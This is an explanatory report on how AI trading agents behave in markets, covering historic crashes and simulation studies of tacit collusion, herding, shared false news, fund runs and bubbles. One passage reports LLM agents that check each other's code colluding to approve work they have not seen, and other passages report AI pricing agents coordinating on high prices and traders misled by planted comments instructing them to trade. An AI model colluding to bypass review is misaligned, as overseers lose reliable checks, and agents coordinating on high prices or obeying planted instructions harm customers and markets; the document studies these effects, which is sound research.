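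The VIX, an index of how much movement investors expect in US shares, rose above 65 before the US market opened that day. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements later traced most of this jump to wider spreads on rarely traded options. The midpoints of those spreads feed into the index, though few people had paid such prices. Some funds automatically reduce their holdings when the VIX rises, which gives withdrawal a new way to spread. A market maker that widens its quotes out of caution may trigger selling by other firms' programs.

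On 7 April 2025, a false headline said that the White House was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs. The S&P 500 went from a heavy loss to a gain within minutes, then fell back when the White House denied the story. Prices had also moved on false news in 2013, after hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House. In each case, traders reacted to the same false report, and the price movement ended as soon as someone checked the facts. Both people and programs traded on the 2025 headline, and nobody has separated the human trades from the automated ones.

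### The crypto liquidations of 10 October 2025

Late on Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Over the next day, cryptocurrency exchanges forcibly closed more than $19 billion of leveraged positions, according to the data firm CoinGlass, which thought the true total was probably higher. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000, and some smaller tokens briefly lost most of their value.

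In share markets, a broker may give a customer hours or days to add money. On a crypto exchange, software closes the position as soon as the customer's deposit no longer covers the likely loss. A trader who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 of a token will lose the position after the price falls by a little less than 10%. The software then sells the token, and no lender can choose to delay the sale. This can start the same spiral of forced selling as in August 2007.

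Another rule, called auto-deleveraging, probably drove away some potential buyers. It lets an exchange close winning positions when it can't close losing ones at a price that covers the loss. A market maker might hold $1 million of a token and bet against the same amount through a contract on another exchange, so that price changes cancel out. If that exchange closes the bet, the market maker has no protection against the token's falling price. The safest response is to sell the token and stop quoting.

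USDe, a token designed to be worth a dollar, dropped to about 65 cents on Binance, the largest exchange, while it traded near a dollar elsewhere. Customers had used it as security for loans, and Binance valued it at the price on its own market, so some of them lost their positions. Binance later paid affected users about $283 million. It argued that most of the market's fall had come before USDe fell, while critics thought the exchange's rules had made the crash much worse. As in 2010, the order of events within a few minutes is central to the dispute, but this time the records are spread across many companies, and no single regulator has authority over all of them.

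The tariff announcement started this drop in prices, and programs amplified it. The most important programs were the exchanges' own liquidation systems, which followed published rules. Some AI agents were surely trading that night, but there is no good evidence that they had much effect.

### What keeps happening, and what stops it

In most of these episodes, some program or institution had to sell more because the price had fallen, whether to insure a portfolio, protect a dealer or close a customer's position. The mutual fund company's program in 2010 responded to trading volume instead, with much the same result. The usual buyers had limits that were small compared with the amount being sold, and they reached those limits at the same time. Problems then spread between markets, either through arbitrage or because firms in one market relied on prices from another. Very simple rules caused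 most of the damage.

Human intervention and trading halts ended fewer of these episodes than one might expect. Knight's staff eventually stopped their own system, and the Federal Reserve helped in 1987. The five-second halt in 2010 is the best evidence for automatic intervention, though the late data leave some doubt. Treasuries and sterling recovered because traders came back on their own, and the crypto liquidations slowed when few borrowers still had positions to liquidate. This is mildly encouraging for short crashes, in which the asset's real value hasn't changed and somebody will notice that it is cheap. Buyers may wait much longer if they can't tell whether the sellers know something they don't.

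These crashes show dangerous conditions that learning agents may face, but they are poor evidence of how those agents would behave. As far as anyone has shown, the programs that did most of the selling followed rules written by people. Some high-speed trading firms may have used machine learning, but investigators haven't connected it to any of these crashes. Nor has anyone compared the same market with and without learning agents.

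Speed is another difference. The LLM agents in Barton and colleagues' first system traded about every five minutes, while the steep part of the 2010 crash took four and a half, so most of them would have had at most one decision to make during it. Some might have bought at the bottom, and others might have read the fall as bad news and sold as prices recovered. Such agents could do more harm in a decline that lasts for hours, as in October 2025, because each would have time to read about the fall and react to it repeatedly.

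Crashes also can't reveal the kind of coordination that Dou and colleagues found in their quiet simulated market. Two programs that have learned to keep spreads wide don't cause a sudden fall in prices for anyone to investigate. They might even seem to stabilise the market, since wider spreads leave them better able to survive a shock. Looking for this coordination would require studying thousands of uneventful days and knowing which quotes came from programs that learn.

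## Whether the coordination found in simulations is real

No one has publicly shown that trading programs in a real securities market coordinate as Dou and colleagues' Q-learners did in a simulated one. The case for expecting such coordination rests on simulations, and there are several reasons to doubt that the results would hold in real markets.

High profits alone don't prove that trading programs have formed a cartel, since the profits can come from bad learning as well as from the threat of punishment. If bad learning is the cause, the programs could stop holding back as soon as one owner tests a larger order.

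Learning also takes a long time. Dou and colleagues' programs need almost ten million rounds before they nearly stop choosing at random. At one decision a second, that is more than a year and a half of trading days. A program that acts every millisecond would need less than three hours, but a millisecond is rarely long enough to tell whether a trade was profitable.

The simulated traders are usually copies of one design that start learning together and keep the same rivals. In real markets, firms replace their software and new firms enter. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, cites a 2022 study by Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn in which Q-learning sellers stopped colluding when they met a new rival, because each had adapted to the rival it trained with. A program that a firm trained in a private simulation would probably also fail to collude with real rivals. But the programs of Dou and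 colleagues still coordinated when they learned at different rates, so identical settings aren't essential.

### Forcing one trader to cheat

In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Hieu Tran and Hong Yu of the University of Massachusetts designed a test for punishment. They copy a running market, force one participant in the copy to deviate for a single period, and let both versions continue. Both versions use the same random draws from then on, so any difference in the rival's behaviour should come from the deviation. To check this, they also ran copies in which nobody deviated. Language models running on the researchers' own computers gave identical answers in 94% to 98% of cases. Models accessed through OpenAI's service did so in only 23% to 45%, which made those results noisier but didn't bias them.

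When one seller cuts its price and a rival follows, the rival isn't necessarily punishing it, because a rival that cares only about today's profit would also cut its price, by 29 to 44 cents for each dollar. Tran and Yu therefore look for a larger response, and check whether the original cut loses money over the following periods. In their trading market, a rival that doesn't punish wouldn't react at all, so they compare the response with zero.

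They also tested agents that they had told to punish price cuts, to check that the method would detect the punishment. Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba, played a seller instructed to hold the monopoly price and respond to any cut by its rival. It lowered its own price by $1.72 for each dollar the rival cut, and the rival lost money on the cut.

The same model, acting as a trader, could follow such instructions only if it saw the other trader's orders. When it saw only the total of all orders, as traders do in Kyle's market, noise kept triggering the punishment. The two traders together ordered 0.97 units for each dollar of mispricing instead of the agreed 0.70, and didn't respond significantly to real cheating. This is fairly strong evidence against coordination by punishment in noisy markets, because these agents were given the strategy and still couldn't carry it out.

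### Q-learners that punish only when they can see

Tran and Yu ran Q-learners in Kyle's market and in a market where two sellers set prices. In this table, a profit of 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the level of a perfect cartel.

| Market | Profits | Rival's response to cheating | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading, ordinary noise | 0.46 | None | Yes, 23% of one period's competitive profit |
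| Trading, low noise | 0.28 | Slightly larger orders | Yes, about 1% |
| Price setting | 0.86 | Cuts its price by 1.3 times as much | No |

In the ordinary trading market, the programs' order sizes were closer to a cartel's than their profits were. Their orders were 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. Yet across 600 simulated markets, the average response to cheating was zero. Programs that counted only the current round's profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, limited their orders even more.

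The programs traded too little because of the over-pruning bias that Dou and colleagues had found, in which programs stop placing large orders after bad luck. The bias doesn't require a rival, since a program alone in the market traded about 35% too little when it optimized only for the current round and used Tran and Yu's normal learning rate of 0.15. The undertrading disappeared when the programs could also update their estimates for orders they hadn't placed, using what those orders would have earned.

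The low-noise result is harder to interpret. Dou and colleagues found clear signs of punishment in a low-noise market. Tran and Yu's programs also reacted in the expected direction in all five sets of runs, but the reaction was significant in only three. The programs raised their orders by 0.41 units per dollar of mispricing, too little to make cheating unprofitable in a market where each trader normally orders more than 100 units. The comparison isn't exact, since Tran and Yu's usual learning rate is 15 times the one Dou and colleagues used, and fast learning makes over-pruning worse. Punishment among informed traders therefore seems possible, but it depends on details of the learning method even in the market that suits it best.

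When setting prices, sellers did punish each other, because each could see the other's last price. Market makers can also see their rivals' quotes, so the price-setting result is a better guide to their behavior than the trading result. The audit is therefore much less reassuring about market makers than about informed investors.

### What language models learn from their rivals

Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models, mostly versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When a model trained against copies of itself, it learned a fixed rule that ignored its rival. In one trading run, the smallest model learned to order a number of units equal to the asset value given in its prompt. In a very noisy market, this rule happened to earn 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a cartel would earn. With half as much noise, the same rule led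 to far more aggressive trading than competition would produce.

In the price-setting market, the lesson depended on the training partner. One scripted partner played tit-for-tat, copying whatever price the model had charged in the previous period. Another cheated, undercutting the monopoly price by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods unless the model deterred it with a costly price war. After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself and forced one of the two to cut its price by 10%. These are the results for the first run with each partner:

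| Training partner | Price that two copies charge | Response to the cut | Result for the one that cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | Near the competitive price | None | Small loss |
| Tit-for-tat | Twice the cost | None | Gains 39% of one period's competitive profit |
| Cheater | Twice the cost | Matches it in full | Loses 18% |

The second and third pairs charged the same price and earned almost the same profit, but only the third punished cheating. The second pair's model had trained against tit-for-tat, which never cuts its price first, so it had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish. The third pair's model had learned to match a cheater's price cuts because doing so immediately increased its profit. When it was paired with a copy of itself, the same response protected a high price.

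This protection was weak. Only four of nine such runs produced a pair that enforced high prices, and in two runs the copies undercut each other until they were pricing at cost or below. In the first pair, price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. None of the language models discovered the price war that would have deterred the cheater, because they almost never tried it: between 5 and 23 times per run, in roughly 40,000 opportunities. Q-learners, which try every price, found it in 49 of 50 runs but needed about 30 times as much experience.

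A firm with no wish to collude could therefore train an agent to cope with rivals that undercut it, and its competitor could buy the same agent. In some cases, the two agents would keep each other's prices high. However, the models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones might try strategies that these didn't.

### Traders that only look like a cartel

Most trading agents that customers use today get instructions in a prompt and no special training in the market. Tran and Yu found no convincing sign of punishment among such traders. Of 140 tests of language-model traders that were not told to punish, including trained ones, two showed a significant response, and about three would be expected by chance.

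Some AI traders looked like a cartel because they misjudged the market. In Kyle's market, when noise trading quadruples, informed traders can hide orders four times as large, so their orders should also quadruple, whether they compete or collude. Two Qwen3-8B traders raised theirs only from 0.80 to 0.93 units each per dollar of mispricing. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is a cartel, the pair scored −5.10 when noise trading was low and 1.37 when it was high. A researcher who tested only the market with high noise trading might have reported collusion.

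Models that reasoned before answering adjusted their orders much better, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 traded at almost exactly the competitive level in both markets. Better reasoning may therefore remove this kind of false alarm. It could also make punishment easier to learn, since the only prompted seller that clearly punished was GPT-5.2, which Tran and Yu ran at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 matched a rival's 10% price cut in full but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions.

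### Language models that set prices

The evidence that language models keep prices high comes mainly from simulated shops. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, reported that GPT-4 sellers charged more than the competitive price, and that harmless-looking phrases in the prompt changed the size of the difference. The economists' argument that the sellers punished each other relied partly on a correlation between each seller's price and its rival's previous price. They also studied what the models wrote and gave some of them new plans partway through a run.

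Tran and Yu found the same kind of correlation with an OpenAI model that they had told to consider only current profit, which gave it no reason to punish. What the models write is also weak evidence, because some openly available models wrote about price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. Tran and Yu didn't retest GPT-4, so these results don't overturn the finding of high prices, but they weaken the case that punishment caused them.

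Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how easily high prices break down. They used a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and ran each market ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds. They stopped a run once all the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of the lowest price for 100 rounds in a row. The competitive and monopoly prices in this table follow from their demand formula.

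| Sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price in the simulation | Average rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $1.80 | 195 |
| 3 | $1.37 | $2.00 | $2.00 | 208 |
| 4 | $1.33 | $2.05 | $1.63 | 542 |
| 5 | $1.31 | $2.10 | $1.51 | Never, within 1,000 rounds |

The test requires a 100-round waiting period, so with two sellers, prices had usually converged within the first 100 of the 195 rounds. The objection about slow learning is therefore much weaker against language models than against Q-learners. At one decision every five minutes, 195 rounds take about 16 hours.

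Prices were less stable with more sellers, but this doesn't show that five sellers compete fully. Keppo and colleagues put the five-seller price of $1.51 only 3% above the competitive level because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers. It was about 15% above the $1.31 that five competing sellers would charge, even though it is an average of the lowest final prices. The three-seller result is more worrying, since those sellers reached the full monopoly price almost as quickly as two sellers settled on a price.

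Differences between sellers often weakened coordination. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. The markup fell to 10% when one seller cared only about current profit, and to 7% when one couldn't see the other's past prices. A language model and a Q-learner never settled on a stable price. Pairing the language model with a smaller one of the same type barely changed the price, although it took 458 rounds to settle, as the smaller model gradually learned to follow the larger one. Firms that buy different sizes of the same model may therefore get little of the protection against coordination that more varied systems would give.

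These experiments measure prices without forcing a seller to undercut its rivals, so they can't show whether punishment kept prices up. In another test, two patient sellers that used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini settled at $2.31, well above the monopoly price. Both would have earned more if they had charged less, so the result looks more like a mistake than a successful cartel.

Auctions are closer to a stock exchange than shops are. Agrawal and colleagues (2025) reported coordination among language models in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both state prices. But when Cahyono tried the same market with five buyers and five sellers, the competitive price was $90 and only one of five sessions ended with trades above $92. Each seller had one lot to sell per hour and could chat with the others. A seller therefore couldn't win extra customers by undercutting, as sellers normally can on a stock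 exchange, so the main temptation to break a cartel was missing.

### When a partner leaves

Q-learners that lose their training partner often have to start learning again. Language models may not, because they can carry a general lesson from one partner to another. Cahyono tested this with two agents that check each other's code. A rule lets each agent approve the other's code only if it has seen the complete record of the other's tests, but the record is always too long for the messages they can send. The agents earn points for judging the code correctly, and since the code is usually correct, they tend to earn more by approving it anyway. Cahyono counts it as collusion when both agents break the rule this way.

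He saved 15 pairs of agents for each of three models when both agents had twice approved work they hadn't seen, then continued each pair's history under different conditions.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents learn that rewards have stopped: both still approve | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards stop and a newcomer replaces one agent: the other still approves | 73% | 99% | 56% |
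| Same change: the newcomer approves | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory: both still approve | 0% | 0% | 0% |

While rewards were still available, many newcomers also learned to approve. Within five episodes, 13 of 15 Gemini pairs that kept one experienced agent were colluding, compared with 4 of 15 pairs of two new agents. For GPT-6-Luna, the figures were 15 of 30 and 2 of 15. DeepSeek pairs learned to collude quickly with or without an experienced agent.

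Replacing one trading agent might therefore not end a shared habit if the others keep their memories. But approving unseen code is very different from restricting trade, and the agents were partly adapting to a rule they couldn't satisfy. When Cahyono let them send complete records, they rejected nearly all the faulty work he had planted.

His small trial with competing sellers gave little evidence on whether entry would restore competition. Three of five pairs had settled on high prices, and after he replaced one seller in each, both prices stayed in the high range in only 9 of 30 periods. However, the newcomers disrupted the pattern by charging even more.

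### Petrol stations and stock exchanges

The closest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad and colleagues studied how stations' profit margins changed as they adopted pricing software. According to Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted it. This partly answers the objection that coordination exists only in simulations, because better software alone should have helped a station whether or not its neighbours used it.

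The finding doesn't establish that the programs punished price cuts. If every station can match a cut within minutes, none of them gains much by cutting, and prices may rise without any program having learned a strategy. Researchers can test for punishment in a simulation by rerunning it with one program forced to cut its price, but they couldn't do that with real stations in a German town.

No comparable study seems to exist for securities, probably for several reasons. Petrol stations compete with a few neighbours, so economists can compare towns where all of them use the software with towns where only some do. A large company's shares trade in what is effectively one national market, which leaves no similar unaffected market for comparison. Petrol stations' prices are public, but quotes on an exchange are mostly anonymous, and firms keep their software secret. The wholesale price of petrol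 also gives a good idea of a station's costs. A market maker's main cost is the risk of trading with someone who knows more, which changes from minute to minute, so a wide spread may reflect either coordination or protection against that risk.

A regulator with access to firms' records could get better evidence. If a market maker introduced learning software for some shares before others, as the New York Stock Exchange did with automatic quotes, economists could compare how spreads changed. They would still need to know what software its rivals were using. Agents built on language models are also hard to study because firms have only recently begun to use them, a problem Keppo and colleagues mention for pricing.

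### An argument about a word

Some critics object more to the name economists give the result than to the simulations themselves. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the 44-page paper by Dou and colleagues. He writes that colluding means having a secret agreement, and that the word suggests wrongdoing. He questions how the term can apply when the paper's own abstract says the programs have no agreement, communication or intent.

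Dou and colleagues use the economic meaning of tacit collusion, which requires no agreement, and the programs in the quiet simulated market fit it reasonably well. Brown is right that a reader who knows only the everyday meaning of collusion could think the programs had conspired.

His objection is more persuasive for the noisy markets. Programs that hold back because of over-pruning do so without an agreement or a threat, and Tran and Yu wouldn't call that collusion either. Dou and colleagues' wider definition helps describe who gains and loses, but it groups together cases that differ in how long they are likely to last and how anyone could end them.

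### Harm that nobody enforces

Overpaying harms customers just as much whether or not sellers would punish a price cut. In Tran and Yu's experiment, the pair of sellers that punished price cuts and the pair that ignored them both charged twice their cost. Showing that sellers don't punish price cuts is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the harm, though it is a reason to change the remedy.

Competition can bring down high prices more easily when sellers don't punish price cuts. The seller that cut its price by 10% gained if its rival had learned only to avoid punishment, and lost if its rival had learned to match cuts. A new firm could expect similar results, so letting it into the market may be enough when the existing programs don't punish cuts. When they do, it might help to make price cuts harder for rivals to detect, for example by delaying the publication of some prices, but that would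 also make it harder for customers to compare offers.

Fixing over-pruning requires better learning methods. Tran and Yu removed it by letting programs learn from orders they hadn't placed, and a firm could do something similar with past data. Agents that follow a fixed rule need a different approach, such as testing whether their behaviour changes as it should in markets of different depths.

Choosing between these remedies requires knowing what an agent would do if a rival deviated, and its trading record may not include such a case. Tran and Yu note that their method works only where investigators can copy the market. For agents that are already trading, investigators would have to build a replica and obtain the firms' software to run in it, or compare deviations across similar real markets, which would give less certain answers.

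## Whether AI agents trade alike

AI agents can move a market together without coordinating if they react the same way to the same thing. Experiments on whether they react alike seem to conflict. In some, language models follow the crowd less than professional traders do, while in others they inflate bubbles or all treat the same false story as true. Differences in what the agents could see and whether they were rewarded for doing what the others did explain much of the conflict.

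### Language models that ignore the crowd

Hansen and Lee, two economists in the US Federal Reserve system, repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino with language models in place of 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Eight traders act in turn. Each sees the price and all earlier trades, and gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. Each trader says in advance what they would do after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader who would buy after the good signal and sell after the bad one is following private information, while one who would make the same trade either way is ignoring it.

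| Version of the market | Decision | Professionals | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price fully reflects earlier trades | Follow the signal | 46% | 61% |
| Price fully reflects earlier trades | Same trade whatever the signal | 19% | 9% |
| Price reacts slowly to earlier trades | Follow the signal | 51% | 97% |
| Price reacts slowly to earlier trades | Same trade whatever the signal | 12% | 0% |

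The professionals herded less than these numbers might suggest. In the first version, they followed the crowd against their own signal in only about 5% of their decisions, according to slides Hansen and Lee presented in June 2026. In another 9%, they went against both their signal and the crowd.

When the language models ignored their signals, they always traded against the crowd. Suppose earlier purchases have raised the price to 80. A model that considers only its own signal values the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it sells either way. This is a mistake, because the earlier purchases are also evidence that the asset is worth 100. Copies of the same model can make such a mistake together. In one round, every agent running Claude 3.5 declined to trade on a bad signal at a price of 30, because each had calculated that the asset was worth exactly 30.

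In the second version, following the crowd can be profitable. The market maker doubts that anyone has news, so the price doesn't fully reflect the information in the trades. In one session, the price was only 62 after four purchases and one sale. Claude 3.7 again valued the asset at 70 after a good signal or 30 after a bad one. Taking the earlier trades into account raises those values to 96 and 83, so the best decision was to buy after either signal. Herding would have been profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, but they never herded.

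Hansen and Lee then changed the prompt to tell the models when herding was the profitable choice. The models herded in 47% of decisions and followed their signals in 19%. Their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of play money. A real firm couldn't write this prompt, because nobody knows in advance when the crowd is right. But firms tune their agents for profit, so those agents may lose their reluctance to herd.

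The labelling of the signals also affected the models' decisions. When red meant good news and green meant bad news, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards, while the newer Claude 3.7 was unaffected. The average error rate across the four models was 25%, but in a market made up only of Claude 3.5 agents, every decision would have been wrong.

### One false story for every agent

Traders who follow their private information act differently only if that information differs. Suppose 1,000 agents each get their own signal about a good asset, and each signal is right 70% of the time. About 700 agents buy and 300 sell, so the price moves in the right direction. Now suppose they all read one article that is equally reliable. The article is wrong 30% of the time, and in those cases all 1,000 agents sell a good asset. None of them is herding, since each follows its own information. The Federal Reserve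 experiment therefore offers little reassurance about retail agents that read the same headlines. Hansen and Lee also say that model monoculture was outside their study.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested the effect of shared information in a simulated market for one asset, whose true value started at 100, rose to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one language model traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. Each copy received the price, its own holdings and a noisy estimate of the asset's value. When the comments about the market were neutral, replacing more of the noise traders with language models brought the price closer to the true value. Acting alike helped in this case because the models' shared view of the asset's value was accurate.

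In another test, every agent received eight comments in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. If the displayed value is 120, an agent that believes the comments thinks the asset is worth only about 92 to 96, so at a price of 100 it sells when it should buy. In a market of only language models, the price was on average five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of only noise traders. The share of the models' trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Google's Gemini, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the false ones.

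This is fairly good evidence that a shared falsehood can turn helpful traders into harmful ones, but the test was severe. The comments included instructions to trade on the lower estimate, so an agent that just followed them would have failed, and agents saw no source that contradicted the comments for 100 rounds. By contrast, the false tariff headline of April 2025 moved prices for only minutes before the White House denied it.

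### Are better models more alike?

Ross and colleagues also claim that more capable models behave more alike. They argue that improving each model therefore doesn't necessarily improve the market, which they call a capability paradox. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied the gap between price and value, recent price trends, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they removed the part of its trades that the price-value gap explained, then measured how closely the remainders matched in each of the 21 pairs of models.

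Pairs of models with higher average capability had more similar remainders, but having the same developer made no significant difference. Together, the two factors explained 48% of the variation between pairs when Ross and colleagues measured capability by users' ratings, and 58% when they used a test of knowledge and reasoning. If these results hold up, customers who spread their money over several companies' best models would get less variety than they expect.

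Even a moderate correlation matters in a large market, because it limits how much individual differences can cancel out. If each agent's remainder has variance σ² and any two have correlation c, the variance of the average over N agents is

σ² × (c + (1 − c)/N)

Ross and colleagues put the variance for a single model at 0.021 and the part that never cancels at 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula then gives:

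| Number of agents | Variance if independent | Variance with correlation 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0021 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 0.010 |

Going from ten agents to 1,000 barely helps in the last column.

The capability result is weaker than the formula. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so each model appears in six pairs, and one unusual model could change the result a lot. The remainders also aren't necessarily errors. If analysts' views contain useful information, two good models should both react to them and will look more alike because both are right. Showing that capability makes markets riskier would require evidence that better models share more mistakes.

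Each simulated market contained only one family of language models, so the simulations don't fill this gap. They show what happens when a false story misleads copies of the same model, but not whether it would also have misled a mixture of models.

### Runs on a simulated fund

In the experiments so far, an agent could judge an asset without guessing what other agents would do. In a run on a fund, though, much of the risk comes from other investors' decisions. *Ex Machina* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compares Q-learners with language models in a game based on such a run.

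A fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can either redeem their share now for 1 or wait. Redemptions are costly because the fund must sell assets worth 1.25 to pay out 1, and those who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W)

Here θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, redeeming is best whatever the others do. Above about 0.77, staying is best even if everyone else redeems. In between, the right choice depends on what the others do. At θ = 0.6, for example, staying is worth 1.20 if nobody else redeems, 1.00 if 20 others do and 0.79 if all 29 others do.

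Both kinds of agent made the right choice when θ was very low or very high. In between, all the Q-learners redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and stayed when it was above, but the language models split. All 30 ran the same DeepSeek model with the same prompt and the randomness setting at zero, but tiny numerical differences between runs led them to reason differently. Some expected the others to stay because everyone would then earn more. Others assumed the worst, or treated the others' decisions as a coin toss, and redeemed. Copies of one model can therefore disagree when a problem has no single right answer, although this makes the size of a run harder to predict.

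### How bad luck teaches programs to run

Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default. The fund paid in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing, which left the average return from staying unchanged. This made almost no difference to the language models, which calculated the average. The Q-learners now redeemed at values of θ up to about 0.85, even though staying was the better choice above 0.77 whatever anyone else did.

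The cause is the hot-stove effect, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and never sits on any stove again, even a cold one. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone has been staying, so that staying is worth 1.6 on average. With the learning rate of 0.1 that Anand and colleagues used, each default lowers a program's estimate for staying by 10%. Five defaults in a row bring it from 1.6 down to 0.94, below the certain 1 from redeeming. The chance of a default in every one of any particular five rounds is only about 1 in 3,000, but training lasted 500,000 rounds.

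The program now redeems, and learns more about staying only when it stays at random. If the others are still in the fund when it does so, and the fund pays 2, its estimate rises to 1.05 and it goes back to staying. But a default hits everyone who stayed, so the others may have left too. If all 29 have left, a successful try pays only 1.31, which raises the estimate to 0.98, and the program keeps redeeming. Random tries also become rarer as training continues, so fewer programs go back to staying.

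The over-pruning that Dou and colleagues found in trading programs has the same cause, but those programs gained from it, while the ones described here lose. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary for the European Central Bank, Anand and colleagues contrast the "win-win" of collusion with this "lose-lose" outcome.

When Anand and colleagues made redeeming risky too, by allowing the fund to run out of money before it had paid everyone who redeemed, the programs still redeemed up to a θ of about 0.95.

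The result clearly shows a danger in one simple learning method, but probably exaggerates the danger from a well-designed trading program. An investor who has left a fund can usually still find out whether it defaulted. A program that used this information to update its estimate for staying would avoid much of the error, just as Tran and Yu's programs stopped undertrading when they could learn from orders they hadn't placed. The language models were never exposed to a default, and an agent that keeps notes on its losses might become overly cautious after one.

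### Private signals that make agents more alike

Private information had opposite effects on the two kinds of agent. Instead of showing investors the true θ, Anand and colleagues gave each a private signal within 0.05 of it. The language models now all assumed that the others would redeem if their signals fell below some threshold, and worked out what that threshold should be. At θ = 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, but this time their choices differed only because their signals did. When the signals were accurate to within 0.01, nearly all the models redeemed below a threshold of about 0.57 and stayed above it.

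The Q-learners, which had all acted alike, now made different choices. Some saw worse signals and redeemed, which lowered the payoff for the rest, and some kept staying while others redeemed. More redeemed than theory predicts, but small differences in information stopped them from all redeeming at once, at least when there was no default risk.

This seems to contradict the Federal Reserve experiment, in which private signals led traders in different directions. One reason for the difference is the quality of the signals. Signals that are right 70% of the time often differ between traders, whereas signals within 0.01 of the truth nearly always agree. The fund's investors also had to predict one another's decisions, and their private signals gave them a common way to do so. Proprietary data may therefore make trades more varied when banks are choosing shares, and less varied when they are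 deciding whether to withdraw their money.

### Bubbles among forecasters and traders

In a bubble, traders profit from a high price only as long as others keep paying it. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 language models into a market where forecasts largely make themselves true. Six agents forecast the next price of an asset, and the current price is

(average forecast + 3) / 1.05

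where 3 is the average dividend and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If all six forecast 60, the price is 60, which is what the asset is worth. If five forecast 70 and one forecasts 60, and they keep doing so, the price is about 68. Agents earn points for accuracy and get nothing if they miss by more than 7. The five who are wrong about the asset's value earn 1,187 of a possible 1,300 points, and the one who is right earns nothing.

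Some models, including advanced ones, kept the price near the asset's value of 60, while others produced bubbles like those in experiments with people. Mixing the models didn't reliably prevent bubbles. Identical mixed markets sometimes stayed stable and sometimes had repeated bubbles, even when only a minority of the agents would have formed bubbles among themselves. Advanced models that had kept to the asset's value when trading with copies of themselves began to follow trends when others did, which could earn them more but could also make prices swing more widely. An agent's behaviour in a market of its own copies is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in a mixed one.

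In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) had fourteen models trade an asset worth 14 over 20 periods. Each market contained either 20 copies of one model or 12 copies of each of two models. The agents expected recent price movements to continue and traded accordingly. They also tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, as many human investors do. During bubbles, they wrote about chasing momentum and riding the bubble. Prompts that discouraged such habits made bubbles smaller, and prompts that encouraged them made bubbles larger.

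Ouyang and Sui's agents followed trends, while Hansen and Lee's ignored them, which is consistent with how the two experiments were designed. Hansen and Lee's agents made one trade and then received the asset's true value, so it didn't matter what anyone would pay later. Ouyang and Sui's agents could buy in order to resell, and they carried written plans and lessons from one round to the next. A retail agent that trades shares every week is closer to their situation.

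Because prompts affect how agents trade, a broker could discourage trend-chasing by adding a warning to every agent it runs, but a badly worded standard prompt could make every customer's agent chase trends.

### An auction that stalls

Traders who act alike can also harm a market by all waiting. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated a well-known experiment that Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers each know only their own limit price, and trade through an order book. If the market works well, six trades take place at about $2.00. Smith's human traders came close to this within five rounds. These are the results for the fifth round:

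| Traders | Trades | Typical distance from $2.00 | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 7 cents | Not reported |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | 23 cents | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | 31 cents | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | 56 cents | 72% |

The models mostly improved on the best offer by a single cent, to keep as much profit as possible. A round had at most 300 turns, or 50 for each of the six trades, so one-cent steps could close a gap between buy and sell offers of only about 50 cents per trade. GPT-5.4 agents almost always waited to trade until the gap had nearly closed, and many rounds ended before that happened. Gemini agents accepted gaps of about 50 cents, so they traded more, but their prices varied more.

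Copies of a model thus shared a habit that made sense for each of them but was bad for the market. A few impatient traders might have fixed this, but Struski and colleagues didn't test mixed markets. More turns might also have helped. The smallest model did best, but three models are too few to show much about the effect of capability. The human results come from one experiment, while the model results are averages over ten runs. Struski and colleagues also warn that prices away from the competitive level may reflect such habits rather than collusion.

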